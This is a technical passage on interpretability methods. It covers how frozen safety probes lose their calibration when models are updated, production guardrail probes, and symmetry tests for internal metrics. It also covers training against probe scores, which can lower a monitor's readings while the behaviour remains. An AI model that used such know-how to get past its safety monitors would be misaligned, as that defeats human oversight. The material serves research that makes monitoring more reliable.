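AUC can stay nearly the same while the share of harmless prompts a monitor flags changes substantially, because AUC doesn't depend on the monitor's threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the frozen probes and thresholds to publicly released updates of the same models. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests and fell by more than half in another. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

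| Update | AUC before and after | Harmless prompts flagged after | Harmful prompts caught before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 0.917, 0.911 | 15.1% | 39.6%, 79.1% |
| Mistral-7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.978, 0.973 | about 0.06% | 73.8%, 36.5% |

The first monitor would annoy users and the second would miss half of what it used to catch, but both would have passed an AUC check.

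A threshold that flags 1% of harmless scores is sensitive to changes in their mean and spread. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the threshold is 2.33. Raising the mean to 1 increases the flagged share to 9.2%, and raising the standard deviation to 1.5 instead increases it to 6%. In the second phase of Shire and Kim's tests, the changes in mean and standard deviation together accounted for the new flagged share to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases, and the change in mean alone did so in 46.

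Similarity scores didn't reliably reveal the problem either. CKA between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B was at least 0.993 at every layer tested, but the frozen threshold flagged about three times as many harmless prompts on the newer model.

Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, without new labels. Realigning the activations, as Duan did, restored the rate less reliably. A Procrustes rotation left the rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases, and a more flexible linear map did so in all 27. Fitted linear maps tend to shrink activations towards their average, which may be part of the reason.

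### Probes in production

Google and Anthropic have both developed probes for production use. The work of Kramár and colleagues informed the misuse probes that Google runs on Gemini, which read one of the model's middle layers. In tests, using a probe for most cases and a language model for the roughly 8% where the probe's result was uncertain produced fewer errors than using either alone.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that uses a linear probe to screen every exchange with a model. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

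Because these probes read the protected model's own activations, a new model version needs either a new probe or evidence that the old one still works. It is unclear whether either company refits its probes for every version. Shire and Kim assume that the probe stays frozen when the model is updated, and they make no claim about any deployed system.

In a two-stage system, a threshold error can make the first stage flag 15% of harmless exchanges instead of 1%. The second stage then has about 15 times as many of them to check, but most users won't notice. An error in the other direction can make the first stage miss harmful exchanges, which then never reach the second stage.

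### Training on probe scores, then refitting

A developer who trains a model on probe scores has a further reason to ask whether the probe still works. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested this on Gemma-3-1B, a model with a billion parameters. They used two training methods:

- In preference training, the model wrote five responses to each prompt, and the probe's scores determined which one the model should prefer and which it should avoid. Once the pairs are fixed, the training loss depends only on output probabilities, so its gradient has no component along the orbit.
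- In penalty training, the model learned to predict toxic comments while a differentiated penalty lowered the frozen probe's score. This gradient can move the coordinates directly.

Afterwards they measured the AUC of the probes used in training, of frozen probes held out from training, and of new probes fitted to the trained model. Before training, about 22% of the model's responses were toxic.

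| Training | Toxic responses | Training probe | Held-out probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Comments, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
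| Comments, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

After preference training with probe scores, toxicity was still easy to detect, even with the probe that had supplied the scores. When the penalty came from one probe, that probe's AUC was 0.942 and a refitted probe's was 0.973, a gap one would expect if the coordinates had drifted slightly. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty mostly lowered all scores together, in which case a new threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

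These differences are small, and each result comes from a single training run. The refitted probes in the first row did worse than the frozen held-out ones, which shouldn't happen with enough data. The toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, too few to distinguish 11% from 15%. Toxicity is also easy to see in the text, so the study can't show whether the method would work for a less visible property such as deception.

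### When refitting is not enough

Training against a monitor can lower its score while the behavior remains, as *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found with a frozen probe. A refitted probe can detect the behavior again if the change was linear and invertible, but it can't recover information the change removed. Suppose an update in this section's first example kept only the value of 3y − x. The harmful activation (4, 1) and the harmless activation (1, 0) would both become −1, so no probe could tell them apart.

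*Train the Model, Not the Reader* reports such a failure, which it calls representation collapse, alongside the drift described earlier. Newly trained probes also lost accuracy, and the paper concludes that the information was gone from the activations, not just rotated.

A network can use information that a linear probe can't read, so a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. Saurez and colleagues trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a nonlinear MLP as its output layer. In some runs, the network was about 95% accurate, while a linear probe on the same hidden states was about 20% accurate. In other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded.

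A successful refit can also mislead, because the new probe may have learned a different cue that happens to fit the labels. Tsatsos compared his probes with a classifier that saw only the text of each prompt. On XSTest, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On a second set of prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

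## Testing and repairing an internal metric

A researcher can test how much a metric depends on the coordinates by changing them. This requires a trained model and a list of its symmetries, but no retraining.

### The random-symmetry test

1. List the architecture's exact symmetries.
2. Draw random ones and apply them to the trained weights.
3. Check that the outputs agree to numerical precision.
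4. Recompute the metric on each version and record the spread.

A network inherits the symmetries of its parts, as Zhao and colleagues note, so we can list its symmetries one component at a time. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) sorts the symmetries of a transformer into four classes.

| Class | Where it applies | Allowed change |
|---|---|---|
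| Permutation | neurons with GELU or tanh | reorder them |
| Semi-permutation | ReLU neurons, attention heads | also split one into several that share its work |
| Orthogonal | residual stream with RMSNorm | rotate or reflect |
| Invertible | query-key and value-output pairs | any invertible matrix |

Splitting a ReLU neuron in two preserves the output because ReLU(z) = ReLU(0.3z) + ReLU(0.7z). These classes must also include rescaling of ReLU neurons and of the whole residual stream, and exclude any transformations that rotary encoding or query-key normalization rules out.

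The output check also catches mistakes in the list. In Cain's check, the scores before and after a change differed by at most 0.000015, which is ordinary rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding error should be far smaller when the check is repeated in 64-bit arithmetic. If the difference doesn't shrink, the change only approximately preserves the outputs, as rescaling a GELU neuron does. Some test inputs should be unlike the training data, because changing the outgoing weight of a neuron that is dead on the training data would pass a check on that data even if it changed the outputs on other inputs.

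For step 2, permutations and rotations have a natural uniform distribution. Scale factors have no upper limit, so the researcher has to choose a range and report it.

Here is the test on a small ReLU network,

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂),

with the inputs A = (1, 1), B = (3, 1) and C = (1, 4). The hidden activations equal the inputs. Their cosine similarity is 0.894 for A and B and 0.857 for A and C, so someone might claim that the network treats A as more like B than like C. Now multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by c and divide its outgoing weight by c. (Rescaling both neurons would add nothing, because only the ratio of the two factors affects a cosine.)

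| c | Outputs for A, B, C | Cosine of A and B | Cosine of A and C | More like A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2, 4, 5 | 0.982 | 0.997 | C |
| 0.5 | 2, 4, 5 | 0.868 | 0.943 | C |
| 1 | 2, 4, 5 | 0.894 | 0.857 | B |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5 | 0.956 | 0.800 | B |
| 10 | 2, 4, 5 | 0.998 | 0.961 | B |

B wins whenever c is above √(5/7), or about 0.845. If c is drawn log-uniformly between 0.1 and 10, B wins in 54% of draws.

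### How much spread is too much

One reversal is enough to rule out a claim about the function, because both versions of the network compute the same function. The 54% measures only how fragile the claim is over the chosen range. Likewise, if any valid change moves the metric across a threshold, then being above that threshold is a property of the weights, not the function.

When a claim relies on a numerical difference, the test compares that difference with the spread of the metric's values. Here the cosine of A and B ranges from 0.866 to 0.998, a spread of 0.13, which is larger than the 0.04 gap behind the claim.

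A researcher may want to make a narrower claim, for example that models from one training recipe show a certain pattern. The random factors should then cover only the range found in such models. If the resulting spread is well below the reported difference, it supports the claim for that recipe.

Some measurements pass the test with no variation. For input C, for example, the second neuron's activation times its outgoing weight is 4 in every row of the table, out of a total output of 5.

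### Measuring something invariant

The most direct repair is to replace the metric with an invariant one. In attention, the differences between one query's logits are invariant, as are the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O within a head. François and Ravera also propose replacing the token vectors with the table of their dot products, which stays the same when the residual stream is rotated.

These products take more room. In a model with 768 stream coordinates and 64 coordinates per head, a head's query and key matrices hold 98,304 numbers, and their product holds 589,824. The product is also invariant only under changes inside the head. If Q rotates the residual stream, it becomes

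QᵀW_QW_KᵀQ,

which has different entries but the same singular values. A statement about the product's rank therefore survives, while one about its largest entry does not. François and Ravera want to build attention and its training on invariant quantities throughout, but they report no experiments, so the cost in speed or accuracy is unknown.

### Choosing canonical coordinates

If a metric needs individual vectors, the alternative is to put every model into canonical coordinates by the same rule.

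| Rule | Freedom it removes | Freedom it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold normalization gains into the next weights | unequal gains | rotation and common scale of the stream | needs a weight matrix directly after the gains |
| Unit-norm dictionary directions | scale of each SAE feature | order of the features | a constraint during training |
| Balance incoming and outgoing weights | scale of each ReLU neuron | order of the neurons | another reasonable rule gives other numbers |
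| Whiten the activations | stretching and mixing | rotation | depends on the dataset and enlarges weak directions |

Whitening multiplies each activation h by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over a dataset. The dot product of u and v then becomes uᵀΣ⁻¹v. If someone had already multiplied the activations by an invertible matrix R, Σ would have become RΣRᵀ, and

(Ru)ᵀ(RΣRᵀ)⁻¹(Rv) = uᵀΣ⁻¹v.

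Whitened cosines therefore come out the same whatever the starting coordinates.

Whitening doesn't determine the rotation of the coordinates, however. After whitening, the average of hhᵀ is the identity matrix I, and a further rotation Q leaves it unchanged because QIQᵀ = I. Such a rotation can turn the whitened vector (1, 1) into (1.41, 0). Whitening can make a cosine reproducible, but not a count of zeros or a statement about a particular coordinate.

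Whitening can also amplify noise. In Cain's handwritten-digit network, the eigenvalues of Σ ran from about 0.015 to 36.6. Whitening made them all 1, which stretched the weakest direction about 49 times as much as the strongest. If the weakest direction was mostly noise, that noise now counts as much as any other direction. Small datasets cause a worse problem. When there are no more inputs than coordinates and the activation vectors are linearly independent, every whitened cosine between two different inputs is exactly 0, whatever the network has learned.

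Bushnaq and colleagues remove the remaining rotation by bringing in the outputs. Their "interaction basis" first whitens the activations. It then averages the products of the output's gradients into a second matrix M, and rotates the axes to line up with M's eigenvectors. Suppose the output is 3a + 4b in whitened coordinates (a, b). Then

M = [9 12; 12 16],

with eigenvalues 25 and 0. The new first axis points along (0.6, 0.8), and the method drops the other axis because the output ignores it. Unless M has repeated eigenvalues, only the signs of the axes remain arbitrary.

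Coordinates can be unique and still be hard to interpret. A follow-up, *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), isolated the relevant features in small networks trained on modular addition and CIFAR-10. In two language models, including GPT-2 Small, the features it found still interacted densely and were no easier to interpret than ordinary principal components.

### Building networks without the symmetries

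Lim and colleagues tried to remove the freedom before training, in two ways. Their "W-asymmetric" networks freeze some of each neuron's incoming weights at random values, in a different pattern for each neuron. Two neurons can no longer trade places, because the frozen weights would end up in the wrong positions. Their "σ-asymmetric" networks replace the usual activation function with

σ(x) = sigmoid(Fx) · x,

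where F is a fixed random matrix and the multiplication is coordinate by coordinate. This function mixes the neurons, so neither reordering nor rescaling passes through it.

The W-asymmetric design worked better, but its theory is less complete. The proof that this design rules out reordering assumes the frozen weights are zero, while the experiments needed large random ones. Lim and colleagues believe that the frozen weights also fix the scale but haven't proved it.

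The designs were tested by averaging the weights of two separately trained networks and measuring the barrier, which is the test loss of the averaged network minus the average loss of the two originals. The barrier is usually high for ordinary networks, partly because matching neurons are in different positions in the two networks.

| Network and task | Standard | Standard, neurons matched by reordering | σ-asymmetric | W-asymmetric |
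|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits | 0.188 | −0.006 | 0.117 | −0.012 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 2.521 | 0.934 |
| ResNet eight times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 1.492 | 0.031 |
| Graph network, paper classification | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.901 | 0.095 |

The two asymmetric networks in a pair share the same frozen values, which gives them common reference points. Even so, in a large collection of small ResNets, the W-asymmetric networks were on average farther apart per weight than the standard ones. The loss fell steadily along the straight line from initial to trained weights in all 300 W-asymmetric ResNets tested, compared with 26% of standard ones.

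In the experiment most relevant to internal metrics, researchers trained one network to predict image classifiers' accuracy from their raw weights. With a plain MLP as the predictor, the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy was 0.39 for standard classifiers and 0.86 for W-asymmetric ones. Predictors that already ignored the order of the neurons also did better on W-asymmetric classifiers, so reordering can't fully explain the improvement.

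The asymmetric networks trained less well. Standard ResNets took 11 passes through the data on average to reach 70% training accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the most asymmetric ones took up to 72. Among the graph networks, training accuracy fell from 84.6% to 70.7%, but validation accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 70.1%, so much of the lost training accuracy had come from overfitting. In the ResNet collection, test accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. That is a large sacrifice for cleaner measurements, and the method can't help with a model that already exists.

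Existing models can be aligned instead. Theus and colleagues change one transformer's weights, without changing its outputs, until they match another's as closely as possible. They do this by rotating the residual stream and reordering heads and neurons. After alignment, interpolating between the weights of two separately trained models raised the loss little or not at all, both for vision transformers and for GPT-2 models. Reordering alone often fails to achieve this. Alignment doesn't affect training, but it makes metrics comparable only among the aligned models.

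### Ablation and patching

Causal tests measure how the output changes when a researcher intervenes on an activation. Ablation replaces all or part of the activation with a baseline, such as zero or the average. Activation patching replaces it with the activation from another input. Although these tests measure changes in output, their results can still depend on the coordinates used to describe the activation, because the intervention is defined in those coordinates.

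Let the rest of the network compute F(h) from an activation h. After a change to Dh, the adjusted network computes F(D⁻¹h′) from its own activation h′. Adding a vector v to the original activation gives F(h + v). To get the same output in the new network, one has to add Dv, because

D⁻¹(Dh + Dv) = h + v.

Suppose h = (3, 1) and the output is h₁ + 2h₂ = 5.

| Coordinates | Activation | Output weights | Effect of adding (1, 0) | Effect of adding Dv |
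|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (1, 2) | +1 | +1 |
| First coordinate × 10 | (30, 1) | (0.1, 2) | +0.1 | +1 |
| Quarter turn | (−1, 3) | (−2, 1) | −2 | +1 |

Stretching the first coordinate changes the size of the required intervention, and the quarter turn changes its direction. A researcher who reuses the old vector would conclude that the feature has a tenth of its actual effect, or the opposite effect.

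Removing a direction from an activation can also have a different effect after a change of coordinates. The usual method subtracts the activation's perpendicular projection onto that direction. In the original coordinates, removing (1, 1) from (3, 1) leaves (1, −1) and gives an output of −1. In the stretched coordinates, the same direction is (10, 1), and removing it gives an output of −3.94. The results differ because stretching doesn't preserve right angles, so the projection subtracts a different amount. To reproduce the original ablation, one also has to transform the vector that measures how much of the direction is present, just as one transforms a probe's weights. Rotations don't cause this problem because they preserve right angles.

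When a change of coordinates shifts the activations, the result of an ablation can depend on the baseline value that replaces them. For example, adding a constant m to all of an attention head's values and subtracting mW_O from the output bias leaves the output unchanged, because the attention weights add up to 1. Suppose a head has one value coordinate, W_O = 1, an output bias of 0 and an output of 2.92. With m = 10, the weighted sum of its values becomes 12.92 and the bias becomes −10. Setting that sum to zero gives an output of 0 in the original head and −10 in the shifted one. Replacing the sum with its average over a dataset gives the same output in both, because the average also shifts by 10 and the bias cancels the shift.

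Patching in a whole activation vector from another input also has the same effect in each equivalent version of the network, as long as both activations come from that version. Patching one coordinate doesn't, because a rotation mixes that coordinate with others. The safest causal claims are therefore about whole vectors, or about directions that the researcher finds again in each model.

### What an invariant metric can still miss

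A metric that describes the function must be invariant, but an invariant metric can still measure the wrong thing. For example, the product of a dead neuron's incoming and outgoing weights stays the same under every rescaling and can be large, even though the neuron never affects an output on the data. Corrected versions of sharpness are also invariant, but they rank networks differently by flatness.

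The list of symmetries may also be incomplete. According to research that Zhao and colleagues survey, a ReLU network is more likely to have hidden symmetries if it is deeper and less likely if it is wider. Particular trained weights can allow further changes that preserve the outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that if two attention heads have the same attention pattern on all the data, one can add part of one head's values to the other's and adjust the output matrices to compensate. With 64 coordinates per head, this can allow the weights to change in 8,192 directions that a random test of the architecture's symmetries would never try.

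They propose an "effective parameter count" for such freedoms, based on how quickly the region of nearly unchanged behavior shrinks as the permitted error ε falls. If the error is w², the permitted range of w shrinks as ε^(1/2), and w counts as one parameter. If the error is w⁴, the range shrinks as ε^(1/4), and w counts as half a parameter. A weight with no effect counts as zero.

Weight changes that each leave the output the same can alter it when combined. Suppose a neuron without a nonlinearity has an incoming weight w₁ and an outgoing weight w₂, both initially zero, and the error after changing them is w₁²w₂². The output stays the same unless both weights change. Testing one weight at a time would therefore suggest that the effective number of weights is 0, when it is 1.

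### Splitting the weights into parts that can be removed

Later work looks for the parts of the weights that a network uses on each input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the full list of weights as a sum of components. They train the components to add up to the original weights, to be individually simple, and to reproduce each output with as few of them as possible. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy problems with small errors. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied a successor method to GPT-2 Small and found components for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball".

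*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and estimates which pieces are needed for each token. Removing any combination of the other pieces, fully or partly, should preserve the output. During training, an adversary searches for the removals that change the output most. VPD should therefore count two pieces as needed even if they cancel. If they contribute 100 and −100, for example, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output.

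VPD found about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average token needs 205. The original model's loss was 2.71, compared with 2.72 using all the pieces and 2.94 using only the needed ones. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training compute. The adversary could still break the decomposition. The divergence from the original outputs was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. Some pieces that VPD labels unnecessary therefore still matter in combination, although the researchers argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable.

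Working with weights avoids having to choose a baseline activation, but some dependence on coordinates remains. The loss formulas imply that rotating the residual stream would rotate the pieces with it and leave VPD's penalties unchanged. Stretching a head's value coordinates would change one of them, the penalty on the squared size of whatever the pieces leave unexplained, so training might settle on different pieces. Running VPD on randomly transformed copies of one model would measure how much the choice of coordinates affects the pieces.
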